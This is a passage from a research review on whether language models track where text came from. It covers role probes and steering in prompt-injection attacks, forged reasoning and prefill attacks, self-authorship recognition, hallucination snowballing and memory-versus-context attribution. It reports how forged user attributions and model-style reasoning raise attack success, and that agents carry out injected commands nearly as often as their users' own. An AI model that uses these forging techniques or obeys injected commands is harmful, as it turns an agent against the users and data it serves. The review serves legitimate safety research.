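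### Does the inferred role predict obedience?

If models obey injected commands because they mistake them for the user's, commands with higher user scores should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b in 1,000 trials of the web-page attack on an agent's file of secrets. They kept the injected command the same but varied the text around it, using 212 templates that differed in layout and in whether they attributed the command to a user, an assistant, a tool or nobody. They measured the user score on the command alone.

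Attack success rose from 2% in the band with the lowest user scores to 70% in the band with the highest. Only 24% of the templates attributed the command to a user, but they made up the entire top 5% by user score. The agent evidently took an unsupported claim that the command came from a user as evidence that it did.

The templates that named a user might simply have been better attacks for some other reason. To check, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of success from several factors at once:

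log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × user score + 0.84 (if attributed to a user) − 0.64 (if attributed to a tool)

For a command attributed to a user, the regression gives a 21% chance of success at a user score of 0 and 84% at 0.5. The user score therefore predicts success even among commands with the same declared source. The regression doesn't control for other differences between templates, such as layout, that might affect both the score and the outcome.

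Ye and colleagues report a similar pattern for forged reasoning. Text written in the style of a model's own reasoning raised the attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful requests from near zero to about 60% across six models. Rewriting the text in a plainer style removed most of the effect. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, their longer account of the work, they say that the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack. They think these models have learned to distrust their own reasoning rather than become better at telling where a passage came from.

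Edelman and colleagues compared how often models carry out injected requests with how often they carry out the same requests from their real user, a comparison missing from most studies of prompt injection. They used tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday office work while reading data that may contain injected commands. GPT-5.4 carried out the attackers' tasks 49.8% of the time when the user asked for them and 47.8% of the time when the request was injected. Across six models, injected requests succeeded between 63% and 104% as often as the user's own. The researchers gave the attacker more freedom than the benchmark normally does, so these rates don't represent everyday use. But an agent that carries out injected requests about as often as its user's own has probably mistaken them for requests from the user.

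### Mogford's replication

The user score could predict obedience without causing it. Certain wording might change the inferred role and independently make the model more willing to obey. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), compares the probe in that case to a thermometer, which can show that a patient is ill even though cooling it wouldn't cure them.

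Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card, and then intervened on the model's activations. The experiment used 16 harmful requests, each with a justification written in two versions, one in the model's reasoning style and one in plain language. The styled versions succeeded 75% of the time and the plain ones 25%. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the reasoning score but not these success rates, even when it brought both versions to a score of about 0.93.

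This seemed to show that the inferred role had no effect. Mogford then ran a positive control to test whether the method could change the outcome at all. The control steered along the direction that separated successful attacks from refused ones, which should affect success if any direction does. Steering the plain versions towards success lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, and steering the styled versions towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. These are changes of one and two requests out of 16. Since steering failed even along a direction chosen to change the outcome, its failure along the role direction does not show whether role matters, and Mogford withdrew the claim.

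Activation patching, a stronger intervention, replaces one text's activations with another's mid-computation. When Mogford replaced the activations of the styled versions with those of the plain ones, success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford also replaced only the part that the role probe measures, amplifying it enough to have an effect, but this did no better than replacing an equally amplified random part. These results give no evidence that patching changed behaviour because of role.

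Mogford mentions two observations that suggest the probe is more like a thermometer. About 95% of the difference in activations between the styled and plain versions lies outside the probe's role axis, and the probe no longer predicts success once the style is held fixed. The 95% figure is weak evidence because rewriting a passage changes nearly every word, which alters the activations in many ways unrelated to obedience. The remaining 5% could still contain everything that matters. The loss of prediction within a style is stronger evidence against Ye and colleagues' account, although a real relationship may also be hard to detect in so few cases if scores vary little within each style.

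### The authors' reply

In a comment on Mogford's post, a co-author of the original paper agreed that the probe's direction is not the cause. On this view, the probe measures something downstream of the model's internal representation of role, and the direction that controls behaviour is still unknown. The co-author added that the team's own steering results had looked promising but turned out not to be robust, but said the paper's causal claim does not depend on steering.

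It depends on something close to an instrumental-variable argument, a method economists use when they cannot manipulate a suspected cause directly. They look for an instrument, something that varies independently of other influences and affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. In the agent trials, the instrument is the template, the suspected cause is the role that the model perceives, and the outcome is obedience. The size of the effect is then a ratio:

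effect of perceived role = change in obedience due to the template / change in perceived role due to the template

As a made-up example, suppose one template raises the user score by 0.4 and attack success by 30 percentage points. The ratio implies that success would rise by 75 points if the user score went from 0 to 1. But this estimate is valid only if the template raised attack success entirely by changing the perceived role, an assumption known as the exclusion restriction.

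The argument for the assumption is by elimination. Obedience cannot have caused the user score, because the score comes from text the model reads before it writes anything. Any hidden factor that caused both would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about the source and influence obedience. On this argument, anything that did all three would be the perceived role itself or a component of it.

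The argument has two gaps. A model's activations can determine what it will do before it writes a word, so a high user score might partly reflect a decision to obey that was already made. The template could also affect the score and obedience by separate routes, so no single hidden factor has to meet all three conditions. For instance, a template that resembles a chat log might raise the user score and also make the command look like the next thing to do, whoever wrote it.

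Ye and colleagues' own regression suggests that the exclusion restriction may not hold. If a template affected obedience only through the role that the probe measures, the declared source should make no difference among commands with the same user score. But at equal user scores, commands attributed to a user had about 4.4 times the odds of success of commands attributed to a tool. The template may affect obedience through a second route, or the probe may measure the perceived role imperfectly. The reply makes a causal role for misperception more plausible but does not rule out the thermometer.

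### Steering that worked

In July 2026, another group changed the agent's behaviour by steering the same model. They put the same injected command in two versions of a web page, one attributing the command to a user and the other to a tool. They averaged the layer 11 activations of the command's tokens in each version, then subtracted the tool average from the user average to get a steering vector. Adding this vector when the page attributed the command to a tool raised the attack success rate from nearly 0 to nearly 80%, and the rate rose steadily with steering strength. Subtracting it when the page attributed the command to a user lowered the rate to nearly 0. The output of a role probe at layer 14 changed as expected in both cases. The group ran 50 trials at each strength, plus 20 with a random vector, which did not have the same effect.

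The random vector is an important control. *Who is In Charge?*, a 2025 workshop paper on conflicts between system and user instructions, reports that steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, and that even random directions increased compliance. Unlike either of Mogford's interventions, the steering in the July experiment was both strong enough to change behaviour and more specific than a random disturbance.

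Part of the reason may be that a probe's weights are chosen to tell two groups apart, and a vector that changes behaviour may point in a different direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference between group averages than the best direction for probing was. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar mismatch for conflicts between system and user instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to only 16%, while the average of four weaker probes raised it to 53%.

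This cannot be the whole explanation, because Mogford's positive control also used a difference between successful and refused attacks and still failed. The two experiments also used different attacks. Mogford compared passages that differed in almost every word, while the July group compared identical commands in different surroundings, which gives a much cleaner difference.

### Does the vector contain only role?

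The July vector contains whatever differs between a command attributed to a user and the same command attributed to a tool. That includes the perceived role, if the model represents one, and any other effect of the two declarations. For example, the user declaration might lead the model to treat the command as its next task, or make it more likely to run any command. A random vector controls only for the size of the disturbance. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of the declarations passes through the activations at layer 11, where a single vector can reproduce it, but not that the vector isolates role.

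Other work suggests that such vectors can carry more than role. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a role direction for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from prompts in which the same command was either a request to carry out or material to summarise. A probe could tell the two apart with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, even when the link between quotation marks and role was the reverse of the one in its training data. The researchers then paired genuine user requests, one about the weather and one asking for a calculation, and swapped only the part of their activations along the role direction. At layers 18 to 22, this changed which tool the model chose in 82% to 98% of cases. Both requests had the same role, since both came from the user and were meant to be carried out, so the "role" direction at those layers must also have carried information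 about what to do next.

Yu and colleagues' direction also worked less well outside the setting where they built it. Editing the activations along it reduced attack success from 46% to 26% in simple controlled tests, but on AgentDojo tasks involving workplace messages, the same edit left success close to the baseline of 34.6%. A direction built from the difference between successful and failed attacks on such tasks reduced it to 21.2%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A direction learned from tool outputs hardly affected attacks that arrived through workplace messages or stored memory. If one general signal for "the user wrote this" controlled obedience, a vector that isolated it should have worked across all these sources.

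A stricter test would use a steering vector built from genuine tags around neutral text. It would check that the vector changed how readily the agent obeyed web pages without making the agent more willing to act on commands in general, and that the agent became more likely to name the user as the source.

### Which version of the hypothesis fits

At least for open-weight models, these results contradict the most literal version of the idea, in which models have no representation of a text's source. Role probes worked on models from the gpt-oss, Nemotron, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and Yu and colleagues' probes worked even when the format was misleading. For closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the evidence here is only behavioural.

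The choice between the other two depends on what a model represents when an attack succeeds. If it represents the source correctly but does not use that information, the probes should still identify injected text as tool text. Edelman and colleagues tested probes fitted on mock conversations of random tokens. These probes detected injections better than the best of more than 100 probes built by Ye and colleagues' method. They looked only at attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. In over 99% of these cases, the new probes classified part of the injected text as something other than tool output, with no false alarms on clean text.

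When asked where a passage had come from, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B gave answers that agreed with the probes. They misattributed every passage from a successful injection and none from clean tool results. An attacker who anticipates the question can suppress these misattributions, so checking for them is no use as a defence. Without such interference, though, they suggest that the models mistook the source of the injected text rather than identifying it correctly and disregarding it.

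Some studies of internal conflict signals may seem to support the version in which the model has the right source but doesn't act on it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, yet a probe on its activations predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased reached 80%. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports that probes can distinguish a model carrying out its original task from one carrying out an injected task, and that steering along a single direction made models more likely to keep to the original task.

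Both papers show that a probe can read the outcome of a conflict, but neither probe measures who wrote the instructions. Any model that sometimes does one task and sometimes the other must at some point represent which one it is doing, whether it has identified the source correctly, misidentified it or ignored it. The steering result is useful for changing behaviour, but it also doesn't identify the cause.

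Yu and colleagues' results are better evidence for a gap between representing a role and acting on it. The role could be read from their models, but edits along the same direction did little to stop attacks on AgentDojo. However, successful and failed attacks also differed along the role direction, with a separation score of 0.84 at layer 24. A model that always represented the role correctly but did not act on it should not show that difference, although the reading at such a late layer may already reflect whether the model will follow the attack.

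The evidence on injected commands therefore favours the version in which models infer the source from cues that outsiders can imitate. Style, position, false declarations and imitation boundaries all affect the roles that models assign, and misread roles are correlated with obedience in both open-weight and commercial models. The misreading probably causes the obedience, but this has not been proven, and in some small models the link between role and action may also be faulty. These experiments all measured obedience. They did not test whether a model also gives more credence to a false statement that it mistakes for the user's, as the common-cause hypothesis predicts.

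## How models tell their own words from inserted text

For confabulation, the most important source for a model to recognise is itself. If it mistakes its own earlier guess for something it was given, it will treat an invention as fact and build on it. A model can also mistake someone else's text for its own, and may then continue a line of thought it would never have started. Attackers exploit this second error with a prefill, which is text written into the model's turn so that the model carries on from there. Trouble recognising authorship could therefore contribute to both confabulation and successful attacks.

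### How one invention leads to another

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a minor nineteenth-century botanist. The model cannot retrieve the botanist's date of birth, so it spreads its probability over several plausible years. The software picks one, say 1824, and adds it to the context. That spread reflected the model's uncertainty, but the context now contains only the year 1824. The most likely next sentences fit that date, such as a university place in 1842 or a first expedition at 25. Each new detail is also invented, and makes the story more coherent and harder to abandon.

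*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave this process its usual name. The paper used three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Ignorance therefore cannot explain most of these errors, since the models could usually recognize the claims as false but had made them anyway to support what they had already written.

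When facts are obscure, the models often don't know the correct answer. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) studied 111 wrong answers from three models, which got only 2 of the 111 items right when asked in isolation. They replaced the first wrong fact in each answer and let the model continue. Inserting the correct fact cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, and inserting a different wrong fact reduced it by about as much. Removing the model's original choice therefore seems to have mattered more than what replaced it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that later errors occur because the model accepts a false statement as true, since the new false statement should then have led to as many errors as the original.

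In longer answers, errors tend to follow errors. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared how often claims were unsupported when they followed an unsupported claim and when they followed a supported one. The first rate was 1.08 times the second in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model. The difference remained among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because some topics are harder than others.

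These figures do not support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The error rate after a supported claim fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest of these. Multiplying each rate by that model's ratio gives an error rate after an unsupported claim of about 80% in the smallest model and 50% in the largest. The larger model therefore did better in both cases. The smallest model's ratio could not rise far above 1 because its error rate after a supported claim was already 74%.

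Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. A stronger model scored each candidate for the next token, and the procedure reduced the spread of the disagreement between the two models while keeping its average fixed. Applying the procedure only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications, which suggests that what happens just after an error helps cause the next one. However, the procedure also uses the stronger model to adjust the weaker one's choices wherever the two disagree strongly, which might prevent errors whatever their cause.

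The model's own uncertainty is a poor warning of these later errors. It rose at the first unsupported claim but halved within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. A standard detector, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, gave scores 28% to 34% lower on the follow-up fabrications than on the first ones.

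Fabrications can also spread without any confusion about who wrote them, since an agent may know that a figure came from another agent and still trust it too much. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows fabrications through a four-stage pipeline of agents, in which a raw figure gradually becomes an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points over the four stages because each stage left less to check against a reference.

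The same could be true of a single model. It might recognise 1824 as its own guess and keep to it for consistency. Snowballing shows that models rely too heavily on what they have already written, but showing whether they mistake it for something they were told requires a different kind of experiment.

### Reality monitoring with word pairs

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026) adapted a word-pair task psychologists use to study reality monitoring in people. In half the trials, the model received both words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. The model then had to say whether the second word had been given to it or was its own, and rate its confidence. The six models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4, and two versions of each of two sizes of Gemma 3.

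When the question came straight after the pair, every model recognised its own words 100% of the time. The researchers attribute this to simple lookup, since the trial was still in the context and the model could look up whether the prompt had contained one word or two. The models also tended to answer that a word was their own, which inflated the score because a model that always gave that answer would be right about all its own words. Accuracy on supplied words was lower overall. Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9% right when the task was spread over several turns, although Llama 3.3 70B got them all right.

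In the second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before any question about sources. Some sessions included feedback after each response. The pattern reversed:

| Condition | Supplied words correct | Own words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% |
| Both together | 66% | 48% |

The result without feedback comes mostly from a bias toward answering "external". The models attributed 76% of the supplied words to an outside source, but also 62% of their own. A model that ignored the evidence and answered "external" 70% of the time would be right about 70% of the supplied words and 30% of its own, which is close to the actual results. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to an outside source in 376 of 400 sessions.

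To separate bias from real discrimination, the researchers calculated *d′*, which is 0 when a respondent cannot tell the two sources apart. Without feedback, most models scored close to 0. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.0 in the shorter sessions, equivalent to about 84% correct for a respondent with no bias. Feedback raised its score to 2.3 but lowered Gemma 3 12B's to about −1, which means that Gemma was wrong more often than chance would predict. After the delay, confidence did not predict whether a judgement was right.

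The bias is in the direction that the common-cause hypothesis requires, because a model that attributes its own words to the user would later treat its own inventions as facts from the user. People make the same kind of error on similar tasks, as the first section described. But these models only had to choose between two labels, and the experiment did not test whether they relied more on the words they had misattributed.

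It is also unclear why lookup stopped working. The full transcript shows where each word came from, because supplied words appear in the user's messages and the model's own words appear only in its replies. However, Ranjan and colleagues used the default context length of the software that ran the models, which may have cut off the earliest turns of longer sessions. If so, some questions were about words no longer in the model's context, and the missing text would partly explain the low scores.

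### Do models notice a prefill?

That experiment used artificial word pairs and models that are well behind the current frontier. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether stronger models notice text that someone else has put in their turn. To avoid content that a model might refuse on moral grounds, they wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as tea or coffee. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that the model answered the same way in seven different wordings.

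They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options, either as an unfinished piece of reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of the answer, or as a complete earlier reply. They measured resistance, meaning that the model's final answer departed from the inserted position, and detection, meaning that the model answered "not me" when asked afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own.

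Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that argued against its preference, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, was at most 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never detected an insertion.

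These rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. With the most helpful prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. But when the researchers simply asked models to continue a conversation in which one of their turns came from another source, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on it, and they did so rarely.

Detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 across models and conditions. Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. With inserted openings, it more often did the reverse. In 28% of those trials, it went along with the insertion and then, when asked, said that the text was not its own. The model seems to have had the correct information about the text's source without using it, although the question came only after it had answered.

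Detection and resistance also respond to different features of the text. When another model rewrote the insertion in its own style but kept the argument, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but there was no consistent effect on resistance. When the argument went against the model's preference, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher, depending on the model. Resistance therefore seems to come mainly from the model's settled preferences, which would lead it back to its preferred position regardless of who wrote the text.

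Even detection relied largely on clues that have little to do with authorship. When Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning and gave a reason, it cited an odd structure in 97% of cases, usually the visible marker that opened the reasoning. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence. Detection was less frequent when the writer of the insertions was given examples of the target model's answers to imitate.

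Success also misled some models. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Similarly, in earlier research on self-recognition, Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to pick out their own answer chose the one they considered best, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

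The best control for such clues was a test in which 14 models read the same conversations, with one turn either left unchanged or replaced. Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Some ability to recognise foreign text therefore remains when tasks and formats are the same for every model, but the replacements still differ in style from the original turns.

### Recognition that never reaches the answer

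A model may react to its own text without being able to report on it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Five models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect cannot be due to one model writing more predictable text than the others, because the answers with the lowest entropy were different for each model.

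The effect depends on model size and training. It was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, showed almost no difference between answers from the model later trained from it and answers from other models. In OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, the effect first appeared after training on example answers, and then only for text inside assistant tags. Later training on preferences extended it to text inside user tags and to text without tags.

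Part of the mechanism is a representation of surprise. A token's surprise, *S*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it beforehand. When a model samples from its own predictions, the average surprise equals *H*, so *S* − *H* shows whether the latest token was more surprising than expected. G. and Lindsey found that the next entropy, *H*′, changed roughly in proportion:

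(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

The sensitivity *a* was similar in all three settings. The constant *β* was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in a chat, where predictions became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Steering Llama-3.1-70B towards higher surprise raised the entropy, so the representation influences the model's output.

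A model can therefore respond differently to its own text because the text is unsurprising to it, without representing itself as the author. When a model invents a date, it gives the date a reasonable probability before writing it, so surprise would not mark the date as doubtful. The model also tends to become more certain when reading its own text, although an unsupported guess calls for caution. This certainty is about the next token, however, which is different from confidence that a statement is true.

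Explicit judgements of authorship seem to work differently. In a 2025 ICLR paper on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ackerman and Panickssery found that a text's predictability was a poor guide to whether the model would claim to have written it. They also identified a direction in the model's activations along which steering could make it claim or deny authorship. This is the most direct evidence that a small model has something like a representation of "I wrote this". The evidence concerns what the model reports, and does not show that the model relies less on a statement once it has denied writing it.

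G. and Lindsey studied how Llama-3.1-70B reports whether someone has prefilled its answer. For example, they asked it to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and had it say at the end whether the answer had been prefilled. Across five subject areas, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that it had. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, leaving the visible text unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had answered freely and chosen a different food, the same replacement could make it falsely report a prefill.

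The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict, so the model seems to compare the answer with the request only when it has to report on the answer. If Opus 4.5 also judges authorship only when asked, this may explain why it could go along with a prefill and disown it a moment later. The part of the change along the surprise representation had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect.

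G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activations as the model's intention to write about a particular topic. A simpler reading is that the replacement changed the model's representation of the user's request. If the user asked about haggis, an answer about haggis is unremarkable, regardless of who wrote the answer.

### Making a model accept an inserted word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published online in 2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, describes an experiment that altered the activations of Claude models without substituting a different request. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually said it was an accident.

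Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding a vector for the inserted word to the model's activations on the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when Lindsey added the vector at layers slightly past the middle of the model. It sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind, which is close to confabulation in the original, clinical sense.

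Lindsey compared the effect with that of a vector for another, random word, to check that a disturbance alone was not responsible. Adding the right vector after the forced reply, during the question about whether the word was intended, did not have a similar effect, so the model's judgement depends on its state before the word appeared. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it less strongly.

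Lindsey describes a range of possibilities. At one end, the model might be checking a stored intention to say "bread". At the other, it might be working out again what it would have said, using activations that now make "bread" a natural choice. In both cases, the model infers authorship from how well the word fits its earlier state. It has no record of having chosen the word, so any insertion made to fit well enough should pass as the model's own.

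### Could surface cues explain the successes?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to credit models with awareness of their internal states. They say a test of introspection must be impossible to solve from the input alone and must distinguish a model that represents its own processing from one that merely reacts to it.

They first re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always guessing the more common label.

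Singh and colleagues also tested the finding that models can detect a concept added to their activations. They included trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed able to detect altered activations, often reported that these trials were altered too. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, the models failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. They appeared to notice that something was unusual without identifying what.

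Singh and colleagues did not test prefills or judgements of authorship, so their objection applies to those only by analogy. It applies to much of what Wang and colleagues found, since a stray formatting tag or an unfamiliar style can show that a transcript is odd without showing who wrote it. It applies less well to Lindsey's prefill experiment. The visible text was the same with and without the added vector, so cues in the text cannot explain why the model's verdict changed. The model could still have been reacting to general oddity, because the vector may have made the forced word seem less out of place.

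*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) strengthens the case that some reports depend on internal states. It changed activations at different positions while keeping the visible text fixed, and asked the model which position had changed, if any. Some internal components influenced whether the model reported a change, and others influenced which position it named. The model is therefore unlikely to have produced those reports only by reading the input, but the task did not involve judging who wrote the text.

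Whether any of this counts as introspection matters less for the undifferentiated-context hypothesis. Singh and colleagues distinguish source monitoring from the ability to represent one's own states, and note that a system could identify a source from a characteristic signature. A model that recognised its own text purely by style would still be tracking its source, just as a person can recognise their own handwriting. This method is weak because someone else can copy the style.

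### What remains of the claim about authorship

At least some models trained beyond text prediction represent authorship. Llama-3-8B has a direction in its activations that controls whether it claims to have written a text, and larger models predict their own text with more certainty than other models' text. Many base models and very small models may have no such representation. In practice, the models that could not tell their own words from supplied ones after a delay behave almost as if they had none.

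When models judge authorship, they seem to infer it from the text's style, how predictable it is and how well it fits the request. They infer roles in a similar way, and the same kind of forgery can fool them.

The same cues offer little protection against snowballing. A model's own fabrication is in its own style, is reasonably probable by its own estimate and answers the user's question, so the model should usually recognise it as its own. Recognising the date as its own helps only if the model also gives its earlier statements no weight as independent evidence, and it may even make snowballing worse. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khullar and colleagues, in which models judged actions more favourably when they appeared to be the model's own than when identical actions came from elsewhere.

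An experiment linking authorship to fabrication would have to put the same false date in the model's own turn and in the user's, then measure how much later answers rely on it. Steering the model along the self-authorship direction could then show whether any difference depends on whom the model attributes the date to. Misattribution would help to explain snowballing if the model relied on the date more when it attributed it to the user. If the model relied on the date just as much when it attributed it to itself, the problem would be how much weight it gives its own text.

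## How models separate memory from supplied text

A model can also lose track of whether it read a fact or recalled it. Suppose a user gives it a company's refund policy and asks how long customers have to claim. If the model answers "90 days", the figure may come from the policy or from similar policies in its training data, and the wording of the answer often doesn't show which. If the model confuses the two, it might present a rule partly remembered from training as the company's own. If its activations keep parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) separate from the context, the model tracks at least one kind of source without role tags.

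### Setting memory against the prompt

The simplest way to find out whether a model answered from memory or from the prompt is to make the two conflict. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues first recorded how four small models completed simple factual statements. They then added a contradictory answer to the prompt, one to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and asked again. For example, a prompt might state that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan and then ask for his citizenship. They classified "Japan" as contextual knowledge and "the USA" as parametric knowledge, and discarded any other answer.

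They fitted a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations whether it would answer from memory or from the supplied text, and tested it on types of fact that its training examples did not include. The best score was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing, at layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B on the words in the question that express the relation. The classifier scored about 50% on the first token of the prompt, as expected, because that token comes before the contradiction.

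This design only tests the two sources in conflict, so the probe may learn to predict which source will win rather than identify where an answer came from. It could already predict the winner from the planted false answer, before the model had reached the question and so before there was any answer whose source the model could have recorded. The probe may just have picked up how easy the false statement was to believe.

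Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflict between memory and supplied text by making only one available at a time. They took passages from Wikipedia and used three prompts to check whether a model could name a person or thing without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted every mention of the name, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes separated the two cases with an F1 score (an accuracy measure that here gives both classes equal weight) of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some but not most of this result. The new probes also outperformed the 2024 method on that method's own kind of conflict, scoring 0.77 against 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B.

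Two further tests ruled out the possibility that the probe was just detecting that a passage was present or that the model knew the fact. When the model knew the fact, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory if the passage was irrelevant, and 87% to the passage if it also contained the fact. However, in a third test, the probe's score fell to 0.72 when the right answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, so the probe seems to rely partly on whether the answer repeats a string from the context.

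The model made more errors when it used the wrong source. It made up to 70% more when it relied on a misleading passage instead of its memory, and about 30% more when it answered from memory but needed the passage. It still made many errors when it used the right source.

### Comparing runs with and without the document

None of this helps much when memory and document agree, because the model would give the same answer either way. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, address this case with a method they call computational reality monitoring, after the psychological framework. They run the model once with the document and once without it, and compare the activations *h* at the last token. For each layer, they project the difference onto a single direction *v*:

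shift = (*h* with document − *h* without document) · *v*

*v* is the direction along which these differences vary most across a set of examples. A model yields 10 to 23 such numbers, one for each layer that passes a threshold. A logistic regression uses them to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

The researchers tested nine variants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 Wikipedia passages each. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random new one, ranged from 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Likelihood baselines, which rank documents by how predictable their text is to the model, reached only 0.55 to 0.60.

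This comparison is weak because the baselines have no access to activations. A classifier fitted to the final-layer activations for the document alone did better than the new method on both Llama models, but worse on the other seven. Using only the size of the difference between the two runs, without projecting it onto a direction, did nearly as well on average (0.81 against 0.84) but was less robust. When the new documents were similar in topic to the training documents, its score on Mistral-7B fell from 0.93 to 0.58, while the projected version's score held up.

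Yu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the method detects whether a document was in the training data, not which source the model used. A model can take its answer from the supplied text even if it saw the document in training, or answer from memory when the document is new.

Even the claim about training data is doubtful. The documents counted as training data date from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so although the topics are matched, the classifier could be using anything that distinguishes older articles from newer ones. All nine models were released in 2024, so many of the newer articles were probably in the training data too, unless they date from well after February 2018.

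On MIMIR, a benchmark that takes both groups from the Wikipedia portion of one large training collection, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, about chance level. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups having different origins. But different origins should make the groups easier to separate, and the method scored 0.84 to 0.97 on books also split by origin. More likely, the method had been relying on incidental differences that MIMIR removes, or these models were trained on both groups, which would leave nothing to detect.

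The researchers also added random noise to blocks of layers. This lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.41 for layers 4 to 8 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but by only 0.02 for the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They describe this as causal evidence. It shows that the classifier depends on information from those layers, but it does not show that the model uses it, because they measured the classifier's accuracy and not the model's answers.

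### Switching the source from inside

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the internal signal and check whether the answer changes. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Minder, Du and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", an instruction to follow or ignore it, and a question about the capital. Replacing activations in layers 12 to 16 with those from a run with the opposite instruction switched the answer. The answer from the context became likely only after layer 24, so the model seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

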